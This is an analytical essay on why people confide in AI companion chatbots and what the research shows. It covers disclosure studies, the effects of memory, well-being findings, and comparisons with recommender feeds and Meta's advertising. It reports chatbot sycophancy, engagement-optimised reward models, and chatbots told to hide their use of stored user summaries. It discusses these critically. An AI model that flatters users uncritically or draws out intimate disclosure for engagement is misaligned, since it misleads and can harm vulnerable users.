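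Acceptance can mean a great deal without being a judgement of what someone has done. A good mother would accept the nurse whatever she had done, but she doesn't feel this way about everyone's daughter. A confidant who affirms everyone provides neither an informed judgement nor a special attachment.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that moderate validation made an AI seem more trustworthy and competent, while excessive validation made it seem biased and too eager to please. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI may have been closer to the moderate level, which could explain why it was popular despite these findings.

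People also seem to be less critical when the subject is personal. On the Social Sycophancy Scale, the two kinds of chatbot differed in uncritical agreement by about 2.0 points in conversations about a moral question, but by only 1.5 points in personal ones. The five-level study likewise found that heavy validation did somewhat less damage in some conversations about relationships. People are also likely to disclose the most in personal conversations like these.

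*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people had more trust in both the abilities and the morals of a sycophantic model. Recognition depends on respect for whoever gives it, and sycophancy can apparently increase users' respect for the model while making its judgements worth less.

### The argument from dignity

Some philosophers think that seeking recognition from a chatbot is wrong even when it feels good. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that it violates the user's self-respect. As applied to companion systems, their argument runs roughly as follows:

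1. Moral agents have the standing to make claims on one another, and each has a duty to uphold her own standing.
2. To treat something as a moral agent is to grant it this standing.
3. To grant this standing to something that can't grant it in return is an act of submission.
4. Current chatbots can't grant it, because they can't respond to moral reasons or hold moral attitudes.
5. People who treat a companion system as a friend treat it as a moral agent.
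6. They therefore lower themselves and fail in a duty of self-respect.

The first two premises come from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on your foot, you can demand that he move instead of begging him or appealing to his kindness. By demanding it, you treat him as someone who can understand a demand and make his own.

For the third premise, van der Rijt and colleagues use the legend that the emperor Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's "advice" would have humiliated themselves, because it could never respect them in return. They argue that a chatbot can't return respect either, although it appears to. They also argue that a customer who complains wants both a refund and a sincere acknowledgement that the company wronged her, and that a chatbot can give her the refund and say the right words but can't be sincere.

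They consider companions the worst case because friendship and love depend so heavily on mutual recognition. They accept that companions may relieve loneliness but don't think this answers the argument, since putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a failure of self-respect.

One objection is that people weep over characters in novels and shout warnings at the screen without degrading themselves. Van der Rijt and colleagues agree that make-believe can be harmless, as when someone thanks a toaster, and that many companion users are probably pretending. They reply that companies often present companions as real sources of friendship and that the humanlike cues are hard to resist. This is a good reason to criticise the companies, but it limits the argument to users who at least partly believe the friendship is real.

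Prayer is a difficult case even for that narrower argument. Someone who prays confides in a listener who, if atheists are right, isn't there. The argument then seems to imply that she has submitted to something that can't recognise her. Most atheists would say she is mistaken, not that she has degraded herself. One could excuse her because she sincerely believes that God can recognise her, but that would also excuse a user who sincerely believes that an AI companion can recognise him.

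Diaries challenge the fifth premise. Anne Frank addressed her diary to an imaginary friend called Kitty, but this gave the notebook no authority over her, so addressing something as a friend is evidently not enough to grant it moral standing. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot answers, but the answer matters only if the user defers to it. Someone who types out a secret and barely reads the reply resembles a diarist, while someone who waits anxiously to learn whether the chatbot still thinks well of her is closer to the senators. The argument is therefore most convincing for people seeking recognition.

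Even for these users, the dignity argument depends on Darwall's idea that recognising someone means granting them authority. Stern argues that Hegelian recognition doesn't require this, since Hegel's two sinners recognise each other by giving up the authority to judge. One can therefore reject the dignity argument and still think these users won't get what they want.

A more modest worry doesn't depend on dignity. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) acknowledge that shame can be debilitating and that people need places to talk without fear of judgement. But they argue that being seen by another person also helps form the self. A man who discusses his temper only with a chatbot may never learn how it looks to someone who lives with him.

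### Whether unmet recognition leads to deeper disclosure

If a chatbot can't provide recognition, people who want it might keep telling the chatbot more. Suppose the nurse admits to one theft and the chatbot is kind about it. She feels better, but the doubt returns, and she attributes this to what she left out. She then admits that a patient was in pain because of her. The chatbot is just as kind, so the same thing happens again. By the definition used earlier, her later disclosures would be elicited if she would have told less to an equally helpful listener whose acceptance could satisfy her.

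This is a conjecture. She might instead decide that the chatbot's kindness is worthless and stop confiding in it, or tell a friend. She might also disclose more because she does feel understood and has come to trust the chatbot, so deeper disclosure over time would not by itself confirm the conjecture.

None of the experiments above tests it. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study felt increasingly understood, which fits the trust-based explanation somewhat better, but feeling understood isn't a measure of disclosure.

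Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, studied how earlier disclosures affect a chatbot's replies. They had a language model play people with various vulnerabilities, such as shame or a fear of abandonment, and fixed in advance how personal each message would be. Chatbots responded differently to equally personal messages depending on what came before, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's framing. The differences grew with the total amount of deep disclosure and often persisted for several turns after the conversation returned to lighter subjects. A person's confessions may therefore change the kind of acceptance she gets next. But because the researchers fixed the depth of each message, the simulated users could not respond to an unsatisfying reply by opening up further.

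A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two chatbots for several weeks. One would accept whatever they said in general terms, while the other would respond to specifics and sometimes disagree. Researchers would rate how deeply people disclosed and ask after each session how well they felt the chatbot knew them. If the conjecture is right, people with the first chatbot should keep revealing more without feeling better known. If people reveal more only as they feel better known, trust is the simpler explanation.

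## How disclosure changes with repeated use and memory

Most of the experiments so far involved a single conversation, but people who confide in a chatbot often come back. Repeated use could increase disclosure as people come to trust the chatbot or get used to talking about themselves. It could also reduce disclosure, because someone who has told the story of their divorce has less left to tell. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could likewise increase disclosure by prompting people to share new things, or reduce it by saving them from repeating old ones.

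### Five days of relationship advice

The best test of memory comes from *Tailored to you*, in which Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

Everyone first completed a long survey about their personality, life events, values and hobbies. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots. The baseline chatbot started afresh each day. The memory chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey chatbot received a summary of their survey answers. The researchers instructed these two chatbots to tailor their advice to the person without revealing that they had the summary.

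Google's Gemini model split participants' messages into statements and counted those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the speaker. The count rose over the week with all three chatbots. It rose by about 0.16 disclosures per session with the baseline chatbot and 0.25 with the memory chatbot (p = 0.011 for the difference).

Over the whole week, people averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation with the memory chatbot and 3.04 with the baseline chatbot. This difference would be statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.017), but the researchers compared three pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one pair would differ by chance. They therefore used a correction that in effect tripled the smallest p-value, raising it to 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither of the other pairs differed significantly, so it is unclear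 whether memory elicits more disclosure than a survey profile does.

The counts were also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not registered them as outcomes in advance. Testing enough outcomes will produce some significant differences by chance, and the p-value for the faster rise with memory is not corrected for this.

Participants also rated how deep and intimate their conversations were, which was one of the registered outcomes. These ratings also rose over the week but did not differ between the groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may share more with a memory chatbot without perceiving the conversation as more intimate. But there may have been little difference to perceive, since 0.3 more disclosures per conversation amounts to one extra every three or four conversations. The increase with memory was clearest for opinions and personal experiences, and the count doesn't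 measure how intimate they were.

The order of the topics may partly explain the rise over the week. The first topic on the researchers' list is what makes a healthy relationship, the fourth is a time when someone hurt you, and the fifth is a difficult conversation you need to have. If people discussed them in that order, the later topics would have called for more personal detail even without repeated use. This wouldn't explain the faster rise with memory, because every group had the same topics.

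The chatbots may also have elicited less disclosure than a commercial product would. The researchers say they changed the instructions for all three chatbots because the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations in a pilot. However, the published instructions include a line against escalation only for the memory and survey chatbots. If the baseline chatbot lacked that line, the comparison mixes the effect of memory with the effect of emotional restraint. Restraint probably leads people to disclose less, so the study may understate the effect of memory.

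By the end of the week, people in all three groups found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. Their attitudes to seeking advice, care or friendship from chatbots changed less. Neither personalised chatbot significantly increased people's regret about what they had shared.

### From four weeks to a year

Longer studies give more mixed results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, for example by expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the language model's internal activity to make its replies warmer, or subtracted to make them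 colder. They also randomly varied whether the chatbot could access earlier conversations and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

Each week, participants rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 68. Relationship-seeking chatbots raised it by only 2.5 points compared with relationship-avoiding ones. Topic made a larger difference: people who discussed personal matters were about 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics in the first week, and about 9 points more comfortable by the fourth. This suggests that personal conversations make further ones easier, though the gap could also have grown because people discussing politics became less comfortable.

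Memory had little effect on most of the outcomes that Kirk and colleagues measured, although people clearly noticed it. Among chatbots without memory, people thought the relationship-seeking ones were more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones. A warm manner may therefore give people some sense of being known.

Disclosure can also become narrower over time. Marita Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), includes a twelve-week study in which 28 new Replika users answered a questionnaire every two weeks. They talked to the chatbot about everything from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range of subjects sometimes shrank as the relationship matured. The depth of their disclosure developed in at least four ways, depending on what they felt they gained and lost by disclosing.

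Some users found it intimate just to talk about their day, which a count of sensitive facts would miss. People who discuss fewer subjects over time aren't necessarily withdrawing, since they may be going deeper into the ones that remain.

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues also interviewed 25 new Replika users over twelve weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). The users' relationships with Replika formed gradually, mostly as Altman and Taylor's theory predicts, but some users began to disclose much earlier than others. The two studies shared some participants, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

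*Living with AI Companions*, the longest study, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively at the start were more willing to disclose a year later (β = 0.28, meaning that use one standard deviation higher went with willingness 0.28 standard deviations higher). But people who had been more willing to disclose at the start did not later use the chatbots more intensively (β = −0.03), and they were no more likely to still be using them.

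This is some evidence against the idea that personal talk prolongs use, at least over a year. Disclosing may still lengthen a conversation without affecting whether people use the app months later. Willingness to disclose also did not keep rising. It averaged about 5.1 out of 7 at the start and 4.9 among the 331 people still using chatbots a year later.

### Two readings of the link with lower well-being

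Zhang and colleagues scored the well-being of their 1,131 Character.AI users from questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower scores, especially if they were also more willing to disclose. Each additional standard deviation of willingness to disclose was associated with a score 0.30 lower among companionship users and 0.08 higher among other users.

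The second figure is based on only about 130 people because few chose companionship as their main use. When the researchers instead identified companionship from how people described their chatbots, the link between companionship and well-being no longer varied significantly with disclosure.

The correlation has two possible explanations. Confiding in a companion may make people worse off, for example by replacing conversations with friends. Or people who are already unhappy may seek companionship and have more to confide. A made-up example shows how the second could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that disclosure has no effect on anyone. Of 100 users, 20 are distressed and have a well-being score of 3, while the other 80 have a score of 5. If 60% of the distressed users and 20% of the others confide in the chatbot, the average scores are

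Those who confide: (12 × 3 + 16 × 5) / 28 ≈ 4.1

Those who don't: (8 × 3 + 64 × 5) / 72 ≈ 4.8

The chat histories that people donated to Zhang and colleagues suggest that distress leads people to confide in chatbots. Emotional distress was a subject of 60.8% of the highly disclosive conversations, and suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0%. People have to be distressed before they can disclose their distress, but confiding in a chatbot could still make an unhappy person unhappier.

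The year-long study only partly separates the two explanations. Disclosure at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. At the second survey, people who were more willing to disclose spent less time with others in person (β = −0.15), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being (β = 0.14). Together, these give a very small indirect association (−0.15 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02). Because the second survey measured all three at once, the study can't rule out that people became unhappy first, then saw less of their friends and confided more in the chatbot. Also, 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully make up for so many missing people.

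Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbots, and to conversations about personal matters or politics. Random assignment avoids the problem that people who choose to confide in a chatbot may differ from those who don't. After four weeks, the study found no discernible difference in emotional or social health between the two chatbot groups. People who had discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

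The researchers also compared these groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than those people, while people who had discussed politics were slightly better off. Those who talked about their feelings may therefore have missed out on a benefit without being harmed, though people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them. It is also surprising that discussing policy with a chatbot for a month would improve people's mood.

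*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports another four-week trial, with 981 people. Those who discussed a set personal topic each day ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

### The case for confiding

There is long-standing evidence that putting painful experiences into words can help people, even if nobody responds. In an experiment James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall published in 1986, students wrote for fifteen minutes on four consecutive evenings. Those who wrote about both the facts of a traumatic event and their feelings about it felt worse immediately afterwards, but over the next six months they visited the health centre less often than students who wrote about trivial subjects. The benefit seems real but small. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis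 of 146 randomised studies of such writing found an average effect of r = 0.075, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

The comparison with expressive writing suggests that confiding in a chatbot could help whether or not the chatbot understands anything. But expressive writing usually ends after a few short sessions, while a companion app is always available. A chatbot also replies, unlike a notebook, and its replies can make things better or worse.

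*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a set of experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came from feeling heard, and it was temporary. The review also describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. That comparison somewhat favoured the human, because the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand.

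For people with nobody to confide in, the experiments that compare a chatbot with solitary activities are more relevant than the one that compares it with another person. A widower who would otherwise have watched television might gain from confiding in a chatbot, though a student who would otherwise have called a friend might lose by it.

The benefit could sometimes be much greater than relief from loneliness. In a study the review cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves. Nobody can know what they would have done without it, and the survey couldn't have included anyone who had died by suicide after using a chatbot. But even if only some of these users are right, this is a serious benefit.

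The studies seem to disagree partly because they lasted for different lengths of time and compared different things:

| Evidence | Duration | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness experiments in the *Hyper Attachment* review | Up to about a week | AI companion or a solitary activity | Less loneliness with the companion |
| College study in the same review | Six weeks | A wellness companion or no app | Better emotional and general well-being with the companion |
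| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding AI | No discernible difference in emotional or social health |
| Zhang and colleagues | One survey | Companionship or another main use | Lower well-being with companionship use |
| *Living with AI Companions* | About a year | More or less willingness to disclose | Slightly lower well-being, indirectly |

The most favourable results come from trials lasting days or weeks that randomly assigned people to have a companion or not, and the least favourable from surveys that can't separate cause from effect. Kirk and colleagues' trial falls in between, but everyone in it talked to an AI, so its main comparison can't show whether a lonely person is better off with a companion than without one. A year-long randomised trial would help a great deal, although it would be hard to keep the comparison group from using chatbots.

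### Who discloses more and who has more to lose

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose to chatbots and had lower well-being. Using chatbots for companionship did not appear to make up for this. The survey measured general well-being, so isolated people may still feel better right after a conversation. They also have fewer people who would notice if the chatbot gave bad advice or if they were spending every night talking to it.

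Some people may become attached without getting much in return. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending even as they found the chatbot less likeable and engaging, which the researchers regarded as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every eleven who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and some of the sadness may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

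The evidence on minors is much weaker because the main trials and surveys in this section recruited adults. However, in the Common Sense Media survey, the unhappiest children were the most likely to take a problem to a chatbot first, and they may have the most serious things to tell. A girl who tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her may feel that she has finally told someone, although no adult who could protect her knows. She is also less able than an adult to judge the consequences of leaving a record that could outlast her childhood and pass to another company.

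A child may have no safe adult to confide in, and confiding in a chatbot might be the first step towards telling a teacher. Much depends on whether the chatbot encourages her to talk to the teacher. A ban on personal conversations would prevent this good outcome as well as bad ones.

### When the companion changes

People who confide in a companion for months can lose that companion overnight if the company changes the software. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 Reddit posts by Replika users and about 4,400 comments. Users described telling Replika about their daily lives, mental health and sexual preferences. Many valued it as a safe place to talk, and some said it eased their loneliness. One said that discussing feelings with Replika had made it easier to be vulnerable elsewhere, which supports the idea that some people use a chatbot to practise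 opening up.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, added filters that restricted erotic role-play. To some users, the filters also seemed to change their companion's personality, and they wrote of grief, anger and betrayal. After other updates, Replikas got users' names wrong or said they were ending the relationship. Such episodes were common enough that users called them "Post Update Blues", and some described themselves as Luka's "test bunnies".

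Disclosure probably makes changes to a companion's model more painful. If a companion has discussed a user's shame kindly for a year and then responds coldly, she may feel that a person who knows everything about her has turned against her. She can't easily replace it, because a new companion would have no record of what she told the old one. Memory makes a companion more useful as a confidant but also makes its loss worse. Even when users can edit or delete what a companion stores, they can't keep the old model running.

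We can't tell from Reddit posts how common these reactions are. Henriksen and colleagues drew on the most popular posts of 2023 and recent ones from 2024, and dramatic accounts tend to be popular. People who weren't bothered by the update had little reason to write about it. But the distress is consistent with Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which people with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder when conversations ended, and sadness rose most in the final week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The trial participants had known their chatbot for a month, while some of the Replika users considered themselves married to theirs.

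## How this differs from what recommender systems do

Social networks, video sites and online shops obtained intimate facts about people long before companion apps existed, though rarely through conversation. They use recommender systems, which rank content for each user, mostly by using past behaviour to predict responses.

People worry about "exposure" with both recommender systems and chatbots, but the word can mean either the content a system shows a user or what her use of it reveals about her. A recommender system might show a teenager forty videos about dieting in one evening, and record that she stops scrolling whenever a video mentions bulimia. An hour's conversation with a chatbot might show her very little new content but reveal far more about her.

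On a feed, a user reveals an interest by reacting to what she is shown, and her reaction changes what she is shown next.

### How a feed ranks posts

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how the software ranks posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. A simple model first picks about 500 of the available posts. Other models then predict how the user would respond to each one, and the software combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The predictions draw on inputs such as the average time she spends on a post and how often she has scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week.

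Other feeds work in much the same way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a prediction of how long the user will look at a post from a stranger. The code that X published in January 2026 predicts fifteen responses, including likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

A simplified score might count a like as 1 and a long look as 0.5. Suppose the models predict a 10% chance that a woman will like a friend's holiday photo and a 5% chance that she will look at it for a long time. They predict 2% and 30% for a post about pregnancy loss.

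Holiday photo: 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

Pregnancy loss: 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.17

The post about pregnancy loss goes first, although she is much less likely to press anything when she sees it.

Companies rank by engagement largely because it is easy to measure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a platform may want contented users who return for years, but it can't tell how a single post affects that, while it can see immediately whether someone clicked. Chai's reward model learned from whether users sent another message, which can also be measured immediately.

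People don't always want the content they respond to. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. A post may stay on screen for a long time because the user is interested, is distressed or has put the phone down. According to its *Ranking and Content*, Meta also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", but their answers reveal little about why.

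### Feeds and companions compared

| | Feed | Companion system |
|---|---|---|
| What it collects | Mostly behaviour, such as clicks, pauses and follows | Mostly statements in the user's own words |
| How personal facts become known | Statistical guesses | The user tells them |
| What the user notices | The posts, but rarely the recording of her pauses | The conversation, but not always the record of it |
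| Who seems to be listening | Nobody | A friend, partner or confidant |
| How the system can follow up | Show another post and record the response | Ask a question |
| What the company optimises | Usually predicted engagement with each post | Sometimes engagement, sometimes ratings of helpfulness |

The ability to ask questions probably matters most for disclosure. If a feed's software treats a nurse's professional interest in miscarriage as personal, it can show her more posts on the subject, but she may look at those for professional reasons too. A chatbot can ask what made her think of the subject. Her answer would correct the mistake and might also include something that her pausing on posts would not have suggested.

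### One miscarriage in two systems

Suppose Ana has a miscarriage at eleven weeks. For two months she had been clicking on prams and pregnancy videos, and now she stops. One night she spends forty seconds on a stranger's post about losing a baby. She doesn't like the post, comment on it or search for anything.

The platform has recorded the forty seconds, the time of night and the sudden end of Ana's clicks on prams, but it may have no entry for "miscarriage". The inputs Meta lists include "an embedding to represent the viewer", a list of numbers that summarises a user for the software. Ana's numbers may change so that similar posts score higher for her, without anyone identifying the reason.

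Anyone who tried to name it would have to guess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in every 1,000 women like Ana have recently miscarried, and that 40% of them linger on a post about pregnancy loss, compared with 4% of the other 980. Then 8 women who have miscarried and about 39 who haven't would linger, so guessing that a woman who lingers has miscarried would be right for 8 out of 47, or 17%.

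A second clue makes the guess much more accurate. If half of the 8 and 5% of the 39 have also stopped clicking on prams, that leaves about 4 women who have miscarried and 2 who haven't, so the guess is now right about two thirds of the time. Those 2 may have already bought a pram, or been shopping for a sister.

Now suppose Ana tells a companion, "I lost the baby on Tuesday. I'd carried a heavy box upstairs the day before and I can't stop thinking I caused it. I haven't told Mark, because he was so happy." The company's record now contains the miscarriage, the day it happened, her guilt and the reason for it, and the name of someone who doesn't know. Lifting the box probably didn't cause the miscarriage, but Ana blames herself for it, and only she could reveal that.

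Ana's statement is much stronger evidence than her pause, though it isn't proof. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a language model to extract users' attributes from chats, with instructions to give explicitly stated attributes a confidence of 0.9 to 1.0 and weakly implied ones 0.3 to 0.59. These ranges are labelling rules and don't measure how often the statements are true. Ana could be writing a story, trying out a letter for a friend or playing a character, as people often do on companion platforms.

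The feed may also have information that the companion lacks. Ana might tell the companion a month later that she is over it, while still lingering on the same kind of post at three every morning. People leave things out when they talk, sometimes because they haven't noticed them.

### What the advertisements on a page reveal

In practice, guesses about people from their behaviour can be poor even with a lot of data. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested how much they could infer about people from only the ads Facebook showed them. 891 Australians installed a browser plug-in that recorded their ads, more than 435,000 in all, and answered a questionnaire about themselves. The researchers gave descriptions of the ads to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked it to guess each person's characteristics.

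With some added background on Australia, the model got people's gender right 76% of the time and their preferred political party 42% of the time. Random guesses in proportion to the population would have scored about 50% and 20%. For income, it chose the right one of twelve brackets only 9% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common bracket. The abstract's claim that models can "accurately reconstruct" traits including party preference is too strong, because most of the guesses about party were wrong.

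Still, the result shows that the content people see can also reveal things about them. Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by political belief, health causes and similar categories in 2022, but its software still shows different ads to different kinds of people because they respond differently. The content someone sees therefore faintly reflects what the platform has picked up about them, and a browser extension could read it. Meta also has data on clicks and pauses, so it could presumably guess better than the researchers did.

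### Posting for likes

People also tell social networks things in their own words, so the difference between behaviour and statements does not exactly match the difference between social networks and chatbots. If Ana posts about her miscarriage and sixty friends reply, she has disclosed it as plainly as she could to any AI companion. She may also have been seeking recognition, which she can get because the replies come from people whose opinion of her matters.

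A recommender can encourage intimate posts without asking for them. According to the Knight essay, Facebook ranked posts by a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. If painful confessions attract more comments than other posts, more people will see them and reply, and the poster may confess again. The ranking would then have elicited some of her disclosures. This mechanism is plausible, but establishing it would take an experiment with the ranking.

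Even the design of a web page can lead people to disclose more. *Human Aspects and Perception of Privacy in Relation to Personalization* (Alekh, 2018) describes an online study in which people revealed more incriminating information on a casually designed website headed "How Bad R U?" than on a more formal one. The study involved no chatbot or apparent listener.

The main difference that remains is the audience. Ana knows that her mother-in-law may read the post, so she will probably leave out the box. She also can't predict how many people will see it, because reach on social networks varies greatly from post to post. Alekh notes that people whose posts have reached the wrong readers tend to share later ones with fewer people. Most companion users have no comparable experience, because they don't see anyone else read what they wrote.

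### Recommenders that hold a conversation

Some recommenders do ask questions. In *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) built a chatbot that made small talk about films or the COVID-19 pandemic and then recommended a film or a way to look after oneself. They randomly assigned 372 people to one of four versions. The first disclosed only facts about itself, the second added opinions and the third added feelings. The fourth matched the user's level of disclosure.

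People tended to disclose more deeply when the chatbot did. In conversations about the pandemic, they wrote an average of 12.4 words after the chatbot disclosed a feeling, compared with 9.7 after it disclosed a fact, and were also more likely to express opinions or feelings. Their replies usually stayed a level or two below the chatbot's disclosures, so the researchers suggest that a chatbot meant to encourage disclosure should go deeper than the user is expected to go.

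The evidence for deeper disclosure is weaker than the random assignment suggests. For this analysis, Liang and colleagues pooled the first three groups and sorted individual replies by what the chatbot had just disclosed. The chatbot's questions also varied from turn to turn, so they could account for some of the difference. The rules for classifying replies counted exclamation marks and emojis as emotional disclosure, so "I love comedies!" would qualify. One person who heard that the chatbot had been stuck at home answered, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!", which is not very intimate.

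The abstract reports "a higher tendency to accept the recommendation" when the chatbot disclosed feelings. In the results, people enjoyed the recommendations more and judged them more favorably than when the chatbot's disclosures went no further than opinions, but they were not significantly more likely to say they would follow them. So there is little sign that people got more useful advice because of what they revealed. A film recommender needs data on which films someone likes, which it could collect without any talk of feelings.

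This system is a chatbot designed to make recommendations, and the information it collects is much more like what a companion collects than what a feed does. Its method seems to influence what it collects more than its purpose does.

### Chatbots that guess

Chatbot companies can also infer what users haven't said. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites research in which language models inferred people's location, age, income and sex from their writing. It notes that users who try to remove sensitive details from their messages often fail to remove them all because the work is tedious.

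Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. The study's software first extracted facts from the messages, then combined them into conclusions the user had never stated. Participants rated 215 of these conclusions and considered 77% accurate. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated.

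The 77% can't be compared directly with the results from Facebook ads. Chen and colleagues checked the guesses against a questionnaire, while Monteiro and colleagues asked people whether a description fitted them, and people readily accept vague or flattering descriptions. Some of the software's conclusions were plainly wrong. It attributed details from a pasted job advertisement to the applicant, and treated another participant's single request as a habit.

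Participants were mostly curious and comfortable, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. They disliked intrusive conclusions most when those conclusions also surprised them. Someone who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage knows that she has told it, but when a model infers a miscarriage from a user's questions about iron tablets and sick leave, she is in much the same position as Ana with her feed.

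Chatbots therefore don't replace guessing with telling. They add telling to guessing, and they supply much better material for the guesses.

### Meta joins the two systems

Meta runs both feeds and a chatbot, and it has connected them in both directions. Meta (2025) announced in October that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts, videos and ads they see. It said at the time that more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. The change took effect in most regions on 16 December. In a 2026 review of four large platforms, the Japanese communications ministry's working group on user data confirmed that Meta uses exchanges between Meta AI and users aged 18 or over for advertising (日本時事新聞, *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる*, 2026).

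Meta gives the example of someone who chats with its AI about hiking. Meta may infer that they are interested in hiking, "just as we would" if they had liked a page about it, and show them trails and boots. This treats the conversation as one more signal, which is reasonable for hiking. It is a poor description of a conversation about a miscarriage, which can reveal whom the person is hiding it from, while liking a page does not.

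Meta says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, politics and a few other subjects to show people ads. In the announcement, it doesn't promise the same for posts and videos. If Ana told Meta AI about her miscarriage, she shouldn't see ads for grief counselling because of that conversation, but Meta could use it to fill her feed with posts about other people's miscarriages without breaking that promise.

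The promise could even work against her. Her old clicks on prams are still on record, and if the software doesn't use what she said about her health, it could keep showing her pram ads. She might prefer Meta to use that information.

Users can adjust their ad and feed preferences, and conversations on WhatsApp don't affect other Meta apps unless users have linked the accounts. But users can't opt out of the change altogether, according to The Keyword's *Meta to Use AI Interactions to Personalize Ads*. Avoiding the chatbot may not prevent disclosure either. Facebook's revised policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. For example, a friend could disclose Ana's miscarriage by asking the chatbot how to comfort her.

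In June 2026 Meta announced a data flow in the opposite direction. Meta's *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) says that purchases and other activity on outside websites, which already influenced ads, would also influence feeds and the AI's responses. Some of this data comes from the Meta Pixel, code on other companies' websites that reports what visitors do there, according to Hutchinson's *Meta will use off-site activity to customize feed and AI responses* (2026). Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta still collects the data, according to Gangwar's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (2026). eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported that the change had begun to take effect by the end of July.

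Combining recommender systems with chatbots could make each better at obtaining intimate facts. A chatbot could use a guess based on someone's behaviour to choose what to ask about, and the person's answer could make the guess nearly certain. If Ana had returned a pram, a chatbot with that information could ask how she was feeling about the baby. In Meta's own, much less intimate example, someone who buys a tent sees more camping videos. There is no evidence that Meta's chatbot asks questions like the one about the baby.

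People seem to care who uses a chatbot's inferences and for what purpose. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, average comfort with the use of an inference was 3.75 out of 5 when the chatbot company used it to improve conversations, but 2.58 when advertisers used it. The study was small and concerned ChatGPT, but the drop is large.

### Whether chatbots are the greater threat to privacy

Cotton (2026) argues in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All* that because people speak so freely to chatbots, companies gain a kind of record that traditional surveillance rarely provides. Cotton points out that Americans have been cutting down and shooting at number-plate cameras while confiding in chatbots that may produce more revealing records.

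Cotton is probably right that the record is more revealing. But the contrast with cameras is less useful for comparing chatbots with feeds, because tracking on a feed doesn't feel like surveillance either. People at least know that they are typing to a chatbot, while few could say how long they looked at a given post.

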